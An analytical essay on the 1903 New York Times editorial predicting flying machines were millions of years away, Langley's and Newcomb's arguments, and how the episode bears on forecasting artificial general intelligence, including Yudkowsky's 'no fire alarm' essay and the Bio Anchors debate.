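# "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly": The 1903 New York Times Editorial as a Lesson About Forecasting

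## What the 1903 editorial said

*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* is an unsigned editorial that the New York Times published on 9 October 1903. It responded to the crash of an experimental aircraft two days earlier and suggested that a machine able to "really fly" might take between one million and ten million years to develop. On 17 December 1903, 69 days later, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. The editorial has since become a standard warning against confident claims that a technology is far off, and some people now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence.

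The editorial was about heavier-than-air flight, in which a machine stays up by moving through the air. The writer expressly exempted balloons, which had carried people since 1783 and stay up because the gas inside them is light.

### Langley and the Aerodrome

The crashed machine was the work of Samuel Pierpont Langley, an astronomer who had headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington since 1887. Langley never went to college but, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013) recounts, he taught himself astronomy and engineering, made his name by studying the sun, and took up flight in 1886. He measured the force of moving air on metal plates and built some 100 small models, then larger ones with steam engines, which he called Aerodromes. On 6 May 1896 one of these, with 14-foot wings and no pilot, flew about 3,300 feet over the Potomac River in a minute and a half.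 No powered heavier-than-air machine of that size had flown before.

The War Department then gave Langley $50,000 to build an Aerodrome that could carry a man, because it might be used to scout or bomb enemy positions. In *The Langley Airship*, a press statement issued in August 1903, Langley (1903) said that private donors and a Smithsonian endowment had supplied more money. He regretted that publicity might lead to "quite unfounded expectations" and pointed out that his earlier successes had come only after failures. He had also kept reporters out of his workshops and off the houseboat he launched from, which made him unpopular with them.

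The full-size Aerodrome made its first trial shortly after noon on 7 October 1903, from the roof of that houseboat, about 40 miles down the Potomac from Washington. Charles Manly, Langley's chief assistant, was at the controls. A catapult shot the machine down 60 feet of track in about three seconds. It tipped nose down as it left the end of the track and hit the water about 50 yards from the boat. Manly was unhurt and swam clear.

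Manly first told reporters that the machine had been out of balance. Langley corrected this a day later, and *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, an article in Scientific American of 17 October 1903, reprints his explanation that a clutch on the launching gear had failed to release and pulled the Aerodrome down. Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, blamed the design instead. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Langley had the best aeronautical engine in the world, in an airplane that "was never going to fly". By his account, Langley had enlarged a 14-foot model to a wingspan of about 50 feet without allowing for the effect of scale on strength. The wing's main spar was about as thick as a broom handle, and photographs show the forward wing collapsing at launch.

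The Times reported the crash on its front page the next morning, under the headline *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903). The editorial followed a day later.

### The argument

The editorial begins with jokes. It says that the Aerodrome behaved like a skilfully thrown playing card and went into the river with a "plunk", that Langley had "prudently remained in Washington", and that Manly presumably wore his cork jacket for warmth in the upper atmosphere. (At the second trial, in December, the jacket caught in the wreckage and held Manly under water until he tore it in two.) The editorial is also careless with the facts of the launch. It says that gravity gave the machine its speed, when springs did, and it makes the flight about twice as long as the War Department's observer reported.

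After some jokes, the editorial makes a serious argument. It concedes that Langley and his assistants were learned men who had "undoubtedly worked out the equations of levitation", and that on paper their machine probably ought to fly as well as a hawk. But it argues that no builder can make exactly what the mathematician calculated, because materials vary and tools are imperfect. It says the difference does no harm in most machines, but in a flying machine other than a balloon, even the smallest error that good workmen can achieve is "probably much too wide".

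On Crouch's evidence, this diagnosis is nearly backwards. Manly's engine was superb, but the design failed. Langley had even derived from his experiments a "law" that a wing needs less power the faster it flies, which breaks down above roughly 50 miles an hour. The Wrights soon disproved the claim about precision by flying an aircraft that American Heritage's *The First To Fly* (2024) describes as hard to control, with a homemade engine that did not run very well.

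The writer next argued that nature corrects its design errors better than any engineer can, because a bird species that needs to fly acquires the ability gradually, over many generations and probably "many centuries". In the writer's view, Langley wrongly supposed that he could match this slow process, with worse materials, in "a single act of creative genius".

The editorial's last premise suggests that living matter may assist its own development by effort, so that a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, while a machine does only what natural laws compel it to do. The idea that a creature's striving shapes its descendants is closer to the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck than to Charles Darwin, and biologists gave it up long ago. Even if the premise were true, it would not help the argument much, because it leaves out the engineer, who does the trying and can replace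 a bad wing within weeks. Langley's 100 models were attempts of this kind.

### The arithmetic

From these premises the writer moved straight to numbers. Suppose that a bird with rudimentary wings needs "say, a thousand years" to become a good flier, and that a bird with no wings needs ten thousand. Then "it might be assumed" that mathematicians and mechanics, working together without a break, would produce a flying machine in one million to ten million years. If the lower figure for birds goes with the lower figure for machines, and the higher with the higher, the calculation looks like this:

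| Starting point | Years for a bird | Years for a machine | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary wings | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| No wings | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The forecast depends on the multiplier, for which the writer gave no reason. If engineers have worse materials than nature, and those materials cannot cooperate, it follows at most that the multiplier is greater than one. A multiplier of 10 would have fitted the argument equally well and produced a range of 10,000 to 100,000 years. The width of the range comes entirely from the two imaginary birds and reflects no doubt about engineering. The writer also never asked which bird the engineers of 1903 resembled, although a machine with 14-foot wings had already flown more than half a mile.

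The figures for birds were also guesses, and they were far too low. Lee, Cau and colleagues (2014), in *Sustained miniaturization and anatomical innovation in the dinosaurian ancestors of birds*, reconstructed the family tree of the dinosaurs that led to birds and found that this line shrank steadily over 50 million years, while its skeleton evolved new features four times faster than those of other dinosaurs. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences*, a modelling paper from 2025, uses a longer timeline, from an animal of about 221 kilograms 240 million years ago to one of 0.8 kilograms 163 million years ago.

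*The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) describes a continuing disagreement over whether feathers first appeared around 245 million years ago or only in the Early Jurassic, but concludes that flight feathers came before birds. The date of the first powered flight is also uncertain. *Wing bone geometry reveals active flight in Archaeopteryx* presents evidence that this feathered animal of the Late Jurassic flapped its wings to take off, which would mean powered flight evolved before the latest part of that period.

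None of these intervals exactly measures what the editorial writer was estimating, the time a wingless creature needs to become a flier, but they run to tens of millions of years, and the writer allowed ten thousand. With 50 million years instead, the editorial's own formula gives 50 billion years for the flying machine, more than three times the present age of the universe. Because the guess for birds was so low, the famous range of one to ten million years amounts, judged by modern biology, to a prediction that engineers would achieve flight at least five times as fast as evolution did.

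### Whether the number was a forecast

The tone suggests that the writer did not mean the figure of one to ten million years seriously. It comes at the end of a column that began with cork jackets, and the writer hedged it with "say" and "it might be assumed". More importantly, the sentence includes a condition that most quotations omit. The machine might arrive in that time "provided, of course," that engineers can meanwhile eliminate "such little drawbacks and embarrassments" as the relation between weight and strength in their materials. This is sarcasm, though serious engineers had raised the same difficulty. Taken literally, the condition means that even ten million years will not be enough unless a basic property of matter changes first, which makes the figure closer to a way of saying "never" than to an estimate.

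The advice, however, was serious. The editorial closes by remarking that to the ordinary man "effort might be employed more profitably" elsewhere. The Times repeated the point on 10 December, two days after the Aerodrome broke up at its second launch and a week before the Wrights flew. The passage that Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) reproduces contains no jokes or numbers. The writer hoped that Langley would not put "his substantial greatness as a scientist in further peril" with more experiments, and added that "Life is short" and that Langley could serve humanity far better than by trying to fly.

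So it seems fair to treat the million years as a flourish and the opinion behind it as sincere. The writer believed heavier-than-air flight was too remote to be worth an able person's time, and the December editorial is better evidence of that belief than the famous number. Others took a different view at the time. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* treats the October crash "simply as one step in the solution of the problem", and its author regretted the hostile newspaper comment more than the accident. The inventor Nikola Tesla (1903), in a letter dated 8 October, called the complaints about public money "ridiculous in the extreme".

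But Tesla also believed that Langley understood flight better than anyone else alive, and on this point the Times was closer to the truth. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* mocks the editorial but admits that Langley's machine was a fiasco. Advising Langley to stop was defensible, but the Times was wrong to generalize from one bad design to every possible flying machine.

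### Later retellings

People remember the editorial for its number. The political scientist P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), cited it as a favourite example of a prediction that was "completely and utterly wrong". The astronaut Dave Williams, in *Why Am I Taller?* (2022), called it "perhaps the most infamous bad prediction of all time". President George W. Bush told the story near Kitty Hawk on the hundredth anniversary of the first flight, and the White House transcript, *President Commemorates 100th Anniversary of Wright Brothers Flight* (2003), records laughter and applause throughout.

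Bush also changed it. In his version the Times had "confidently explained" why all attempts at flight were doomed, "it might be assumed" became "would require", and the Wrights flew eight weeks after the editorial. The actual interval was 69 days. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), in *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, follows the argument with more care than most, but ends the quotation just before the proviso and calls the result the newspaper's "best estimate". The number in its title is one million years in days, minus those 69 days. Daisy Edwards (2025), in *In 1903, the New York Times predicted ...*, presented the top of the range as the minimum, "at least 10,000,000 years", and attributed to the paper the words "Not in our lifetime", which do not appear in the editorial.

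The editorial is about Langley and does not mention the Wrights, though retellings often give the impression that the Times was mocking them. It also does not claim that people would never leave the ground, which balloonists had first done 120 years earlier. Even full transcriptions can contain errors. One that circulates online ends the proviso with "organic materials", but the writer had just contrasted living creatures with the passive matter of machines, so the sentence only makes sense with "inorganic".

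## The lesson Yudkowsky draws from the history of flight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the history of flight in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The essay responds to people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for and proposed to start when it was near. Yudkowsky replied that no clear signal would tell them when to start. He used "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, and he expected AGI to arrive without one. He supported this with an argument about forecasting that uses flight and nuclear energy as its main historical examples.

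### Why "decades away" is weak evidence

Yudkowsky argues that five years before important technologies arrive, they very often still seem decades away to the public, to scientists outside the leading group and even to scientists inside it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in about 1940 that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years away, but says he did not keep the reference.

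Yudkowsky argues that people who call a technology fifty years away are mostly reporting that they do not see how to build it. They would feel the same whether the missing idea was fifty years away or two. A listener may therefore learn little about when the technology will arrive, even from a sincere forecast by a very able person.

When an expert says "I don't see how," a listener should multiply the odds that the technology is two years away rather than fifty by a ratio. That ratio is how often experts say this when the technology is two years away, divided by how often they say it when it is fifty years away. If they say it equally often, the odds don't change. In practice the ratio must be somewhat below one, because near the end somebody usually does see how to build it. Yudkowsky grants that Fermi no longer thought a reactor remote three months before he built it. Suppose that experts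 always make the remark at fifty years' distance and make it half the time at two. The remark then halves the odds of the early date, which is evidence against that date but much too weak to rule it out.

The argument applies even more strongly to people outside the leading project. A technology arrives when the best-informed people in the field can build it, so its timing depends on what Yudkowsky calls peak knowledge. Most experts have only average knowledge, and they estimate how long it will take by how hard the problem looks to them. While Fermi's pile was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist who knew nothing of the project could reasonably have believed that nuclear energy was fifty years away. To know that AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can know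 this until almost all of them have been found.

One reader objected that seeing no sign of a finished system is at least weak evidence that nobody has one. That is correct, but the evidence is weaker when the leading developers work in secret. Most of the world, for example, learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky also uses a remark by Ernest Rutherford to argue that researchers judge a technology's difficulty by their current tools, though it will be built with later ones. In 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". (Yudkowsky mistakenly describes this as a remark about fission, which wasn't discovered until the end of 1938.) Physicists in 1933 split atoms by bombarding them with particles, and Yudkowsky suspects that this slow, laborious work colored their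 judgment. He sees the same thing in AI researchers who stress how hard their work is. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate could now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the people making confident forecasts had worked them out. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not reach within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result had been between 50 and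 60%, and within months researchers reached about 70%. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can say what AI will not do in ten years should find the two-year question easy. This doesn't quite follow. An engineer in 1903 might have hesitated to name a feat that no glider would manage by 1905, and still have been right that nobody would fly across the Atlantic by then.

None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky points out that people were also calling powered flight decades away when it really was decades away, and that people had been saying "fifty years" about AGI for sixty years. In a 2021 piece, he adds that others had predicted flight decades too early. He concludes that outsiders can rarely time a major development with confidence more than a year or two ahead. This applies to confident predictions of early dates as well as late ones.

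### Wilbur Wright's remark and the editorial

The story about Wilbur Wright comes from the speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. In the version printed by Aviation Quotations, he admitted that he had told Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". Two years later the brothers were making flights. He said this proof of his "inability as a prophet" had shocked him so much that he had avoided making predictions ever since.

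The evidence for the forecast is a joke that Wilbur told against himself seven years later, to an admiring audience. That is no reason to disbelieve it, but he may have chosen the round number to suit the occasion, and other writers give a very different one. In 1901 the brothers had flown only gliders and had no engine, and Wilbur was discouraged. They kept working despite his forecast, whereas the Times concluded from its own pessimism that able people should find something else to do.

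Yudkowsky's essay does not mention the Times editorial anywhere, nor does it mention Langley. It says in general terms that the newspapers of the period show how little people knew about which signs mattered. The editorial enters his case later, through the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft, noted that the book takes lessons about technology from the Wright brothers, among others. The printed introduction has Wilbur's remark and not the editorial. The editorial appears in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*

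Yudkowsky and Soares write that two years after Wilbur's "dejected prediction" of a thousand years, the Times "confidently asserted it would take a million", and that the Wrights flew two months and eight days later. "Confidently asserted" is too strong, since the Times wrote "it might be assumed", but a note on the same page quotes the whole sentence, including its proviso. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that readers should distrust media claims about what can and cannot happen soon. As a modern example, they cite a May 2025 Times article which reported that scientists had no hard evidence that current technology could do even simple things like recognizing irony. They say AI systems had been able to recognize irony since at least late 2024.

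The two stories support different conclusions. Wilbur knew as much about flight as anyone alive, so his mistake suggests that even the most knowledgeable people may not be able to predict a date two years ahead. The editorial writer was an outsider commenting on someone else's crash, so his failure to foresee the Wrights' flight that winter is not very surprising. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions, is a better parallel to Wilbur, and the If Anyone Builds It page discusses him too. When Szilard wrote to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years.

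### Unlucky estimates and absurd ones

A reader of the 2017 essay responded with the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of remaining rolls is always 20, no matter how many have failed, because each roll is independent. Just before the 1 appears, the roller will still expect to need 20 more rolls but will need only one. The estimate is sound, even though the roller can foresee this error and can't avoid it.

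This is a constant-chance model, in which an event has the same probability of happening in every period until it happens. If the mean wait is *m* years, the chance in any one year is 1/*m*, and the chance that the event comes within *t* years is

1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*t*,

which is very close to *t*/*m* when *t* is small compared with *m*. Applied to the forecasts about flight, the formula gives these results:

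| Forecast, read as a mean wait | Time until the flights | Chance of arrival in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (Wilbur, by his own account) | about 2 years | 4%, or 1 in 25 |
| 1,000 years (Wilbur, in the other version) | about 2 years | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 1 million years (editorial, low end) | 69 days | about 1 in 5 million |
| 10 million years (editorial, high end) | 69 days | about 1 in 50 million |

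If 25 people each correctly estimate a mean wait of fifty years for a different, unrelated invention, each has about a 1 in 25 chance of seeing it within two years. On average, one of them will look foolish through bad luck. Fermi's 90% confidence left a one in ten chance that he was wrong, so his error is even less surprising. Good forecasters would produce a few such stories, so the stories alone cannot show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

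Modeling Wilbur's forecast this way is generous to him for two reasons. Taken strictly, his words rule out flight before 1951, and treating them as an average adds a doubt he may not have felt. The model also assumes that the chance of success was the same every year. Inventors learn from their failures, so the chance was presumably rising, and Wilbur was better placed than almost anyone to notice.

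But the die also fits the essay well. Yudkowsky guesses that the best forecasters before a breakthrough were the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", both when the event was decades away and when it was a day away. A forecaster who talks like the dice player can truthfully give fifty years as the expected wait, and will add that there is a 4% chance of arrival within two. Yudkowsky objects to keeping the fifty years and forgetting the 4%, because even that chance may be reason enough to start preparing for a dangerous technology.

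Bad luck cannot excuse a mean of one million years, because holding it requires being almost certain that the chance of success in any given year is about one in a million, and nobody in 1903 had grounds for such certainty. If the writer had allowed even a 1% chance that the true mean was fifty years, the probability of flight within 69 days would have been at least 1 in 27,000, about 200 times higher than the million-year figure implies. Taken literally, the forecast is absurd because it makes no allowance for the forecaster being mistaken. The sincere opinion behind it is compatible with a mean of a century or two, and that forecast would have been wrong in the same ordinary way as Wilbur's.

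### Dates taken from biology

The editorial based its estimate of a million years on evolution. People who forecast AGI's arrival have also used biology, though they usually start from computation. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. Yudkowsky argued against this way of reasoning in a 2021 dialogue called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main target was a 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

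Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some guesses were based on the human brain. Another was based on all the computation animal brains have performed during evolution, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23. She took a weighted average of the guesses, projected how fast affordable computation would grow, and worked out when there would be enough to train such an AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

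Yudkowsky objects that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he notes, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no reason to trust the same inference when the resource is computation. How much computation AGI needs depends on how well its builders understand intelligence. Their understanding keeps growing, and nobody has a graph of it or of how it reduces the computation required.

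The editorial gives no reason for the multiplier it uses to convert the time birds took to evolve flight into the time engineers would need. Yudkowsky would say that Cotra's conversion from brains to machines is also a guess, though a far more careful one.

The editorial, however, treated evolution's pace as a minimum for engineers, while Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's figures as something closer to a maximum. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and again in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that the figures describe one very expensive route to transformative AI, and that by the time somebody can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Such an estimate can be useful without giving the right date, and it does not assume that people will take the expensive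 route.

Yudkowsky answered that a route gives an upper limit only if it works, and he doubted that this one would. He mostly suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender.

They also disagreed about Moravec. Yudkowsky treated 2010 as a plain failure. Karnofsky thought a forecast of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988, was impressively good compared with the common view that AGI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Readers of the dialogue went back to *Mind Children* and found that 2010 was Moravec's date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain. He expected the same power in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. On that reading,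 the forecast has not failed. Yudkowsky also reported that in 1999, as a teenager, he had wrongly named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself past human level.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted Yudkowsky's objection but thought it pointed to later dates. The commenter compared predicting AGI from computing power to predicting fusion power from the date when factories can mass-produce the magnets, which may be long before the reactor is ready. The commenter seems right about the objection itself, because an estimate of an unknown conversion factor can be too low as easily as too high. Yudkowsky needed a further premise to get an earlier date than Cotra's. His premise was that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better methods first.

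Five years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most informed estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's date was too late, but the new kind of method he expected has not appeared. AI has improved largely through more computation, as Cotra assumed. Alexander attributes most of her error to her estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed. She based that estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part.

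By Alexander's figures, forecasters expected effective computation, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, maintains that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. It argues that the hard part was always estimating how much computation AGI requires, that Cotra got this seriously wrong, and that a later forecaster who praised her model had replaced her biological figures with his own. Alexander thinks her figures have held up well, partly because the highest and lowest cancel out. Nobody can settle this until AGI exists and someone can measure how much computation it took. Cotra's readers could at least replace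 a faulty number with a measured one and get a new date, 2030 in one recalculation, whereas a reader in 1903 who doubted the editorial's multiplier had no measured number to use instead.

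## What informed people believed about flight in 1903

Several eminent experts in 1903 shared the Times's opinion about flight, so the mistake was not confined to journalists. Thirteen days after the editorial appeared, one of the best-known scientists in America published a longer and more careful case for the same view.

### The eminent skeptics

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and mathematician, first stated his doubts in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he rejected the popular inference that the twentieth century would bring flight because the nineteenth had brought so many other wonders. He wrote that a person asked in 1800 to imagine the future would probably have predicted the flying machine but not the railway, the steamship, the telegraph or the telephone. Inventors had solved problems other than the ones people had studied longest. He compared flight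 with squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

The comparison with squaring the circle is weak, because flight has a working example in birds and squaring the circle has none. Newcomb discussed birds in "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine", which he published in the Independent, a weekly magazine, on 22 October 1903 and reprinted in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He argued that a bird is a complete machine with its own brain, whereas a flying machine has to carry a man, who adds 150 pounds of dead weight. He also considered engines clumsy substitutes for muscle. He concluded that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", such as a far stronger material or a way to reverse gravity.

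Critics like to quote Newcomb's claim that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces can carry men long distances through the air, and that the demonstration of this is as complete as any in physics. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* traces the passage only to his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy*. But according to the book's preface, the chapter came mainly from the Independent and partly from McClure's, so the passage may be older. Other differences between the book and what he wrote in 1903 suggest that he had grown more certain. In 1903 he thought it "quite likely" that the new century would see natural forces that would let people fly between continents, and in the book he called this "not impossible". He also dropped a disclaimer that the failure of flight was not "a necessary conclusion from any past experience", although the Wrights had flown 24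 miles by the time the book came out. Another line that people often attribute to him, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source.

Rear Admiral George Melville, the U.S. Navy's engineer-in-chief, based his doubts on past failures. In a 1901 passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012), he wrote that hardly any other field had produced so little from so much inventive effort, and that man was "no nearer fulfillment" than when he first dreamed of flying. But Melville was talking about "a commercial solution", which the Wrights did not have in 1903.

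In December 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join Britain's Aeronautical Society because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints the letter along with the opposite opinion of its recipient, Baden-Powell, a soldier who built kites large enough to lift a man. A few months after receiving it, Baden-Powell wrote that aerial navigation would very probably feature in the next great war. Kelvin's letter is good evidence of what a great physicist felt about flight, but he wrote it seven years before the Wrights flew, gave no argument, and showed no sign of having studied the question. Few people had studied it; the Society had 39 members in March 1897.

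### The argument from scale

Newcomb's main technical argument was geometrical. Doubling every length in a machine makes its surfaces four times as large but its volume, and therefore its weight, eight times as large, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. In general, multiplying the lengths by *k* multiplies the load on each square foot by *k*³/*k*² = *k*.

Newcomb imagined a watchmaker's machine that could fly around a room carrying a button. A copy with every part twice as long might lift two or three buttons, but never more than four, and after enough enlargements the machine could not lift itself. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper's digest of the Independent article, confirms that he used this example in 1903.

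The geometry is correct, and the Wrights had seen its effect as boys. In their 1908 article in The Century, they describe building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and finding that the larger ones flew worse. But a builder can't work out from geometry alone how large is too large. Newcomb never did the calculation for an actual machine. When he asked whether a machine of any size could carry a person, he replied only that "we may well hesitate" to say yes.

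He also treated the lifting power of a square foot of wing as fixed, when it depends on speed. In level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, and

*W*/*S* = ½*ρv*²*C*,

where *S* is the wing area, *ρ* the density of the air, *v* the speed through the air, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. To carry twice the load per square foot, the same wing at the same angle must fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. This takes a stronger engine. Drag rises eightfold with the weight, and power is drag times speed, so the doubled machine needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb expected its engine to supply between four and eight times. Size does carry a penalty, then, and the question is whether a machine big enough for a man can afford it.

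The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed 338.61 kilograms with its pilot and had 47.3 square meters of wing and a 12-horsepower engine. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain who was building his own machine, reported these figures in an early 1904 letter, reprinted in the editor's notes to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1904). In Popular Science Monthly, Octave Chanute, a retired engineer who had become the leading American authority on flight, described two earlier full-size machines. Hiram Maxim's ran on rails in England, and Clément Ader built his for the French War Department. The table compares the Flyer's figures with those from Chanute (1904).

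| Machine | Weight (lb) | Wing area (sq ft) | Horsepower | Pounds per sq ft | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 363 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 270 | 40 | 4.1 | 27 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 747 | 509 | 12 | 1.5 | 62 |

A half-size copy of the Flyer would have weighed about 93 pounds and carried 0.73 pounds on each square foot of wing. By the formula, it could have flown at 22 miles an hour. The real Flyer averaged 31 miles an hour through the air, according to Orville's telegram to his father, reprinted in NASA's history *The Achievement of Flight* (2003). Doubling the size therefore required nine more miles an hour and a bigger engine.

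Newcomb came close to this calculation himself. He wrote that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a speed of no more than "a few hundred feet a second". For his 150-pound man, that is a load of 1.5 pounds per square foot. The Flyer carried almost exactly the same load per square foot at about 45 feet a second. Newcomb also knew of Maxim's experiment, in which the air held up all four tons of the machine, more than ten times the weight of the Flyer, at 36 miles an hour. So by 1894 there was good evidence that wings could lift a person.

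Besides, the law covers only machines built to the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect by combining many small machines. Newcomb admitted that this was "quite true", then pictured hummingbirds carrying a party of excursionists. The Flyer used a modest form of Bell's idea, with two wings, one above the other. This doubled the wing area without doubling the span and let the brothers brace the wings against each other with wire. In 1901 Newcomb had wanted a metal sheet 20 meters square and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. The Wrights flew with cloth on a wooden frame and about an eighth of that area.

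Gasoline engines had also become much lighter since 1890. In *Progress in Flying Machines*, Chanute reported that the lightest engines of that year weighed 60 pounds per horsepower for steam and 88 for gas. At those rates a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 or 1,056 pounds, and the whole Flyer weighed 747. Newcomb's pessimism would have been hard to answer in 1890, but he considered only steam and electricity in his essay, even though the Aerodrome whose crash prompted it had a gasoline engine. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that his machine required no new force or material.

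The law did apply to Langley's full-size Aerodrome, which was an enlarged version of his model. Chanute, judging from newspaper photographs, thought the enlargement must have made it very frail. Newcomb's argument was a good reason to doubt that machine, but he wrongly applied it to all flying machines.

### Whether a machine that stops must fall

Newcomb also thought that a flying machine could never land. Only speed would hold it up, so he asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" A pilot who slowed down would begin to fall, and one who stopped would drop as "a dead mass". Newcomb argued that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but any breakdown in the air would be fatal.

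An airplane needs speed through the air, but if the engine fails, the pilot can lower the nose and glide, and gravity will keep the machine moving fast enough for its wings to work. Just above the ground, the pilot raises the nose, which increases *C* in the formula and lets the wings carry the weight at a lower speed. This also increases drag, which Newcomb counted as an objection, but the drag helps the pilot slow down to land. He was right that wings cannot carry the weight below a certain speed, and a pilot who lets this happen high up may well be killed.

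By 1903 people had landed thousands of times. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made more than 2,000 glides before he died in 1896 after a gust upset his glider. The Wrights made nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902. In the autumn of 1903 their glider could stay over one spot for a considerable time without descending, because the wind supplied the airspeed. Newcomb nevertheless wrote that not even the most imaginative inventor had yet put on paper a workable way to land.

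### Experts who expected success

Newcomb's 1901 article also made a prediction that was already false. He wrote that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Five years earlier, Langley, a fellow astronomer in Washington, had flown a steam-driven machine with 14-foot wings. Langley and Manly write in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II* that, as far as Langley knew, no such machine had stayed up for half a minute before May 1896, and nearly all of those that flew for a few seconds were little more than toys driven by rubber springs. Langley flew a model again that November, and on 8 August 1903 he flew a quarter-size model of the piloted Aerodrome.

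These flights proved that an engine could keep a winged machine in the air, but not that a person could control one. Chanute warned that models "seldom fly twice alike" and thought gliding was the better preparation. He had stayed with the Wrights at their camp near Kitty Hawk in 1901 and 1902. In Paris in April 1903, he found French experimenters losing interest in balloons and planning to repeat the American gliding experiments. That August he published plans of the Wrights' 1902 glider in the French journal L'Aérophile. Anyone who followed the specialist press could therefore have known about the Wrights' gliders before the editorial appeared.

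In his 1904 article, Chanute blamed the failures of Maxim, Ader and Langley on poor stability and thought all three might have flown with proper balance and strength. He wrote this after the Wrights had succeeded, so hindsight may have made his view clearer, but he had been experimenting with ways to balance gliders since 1896.

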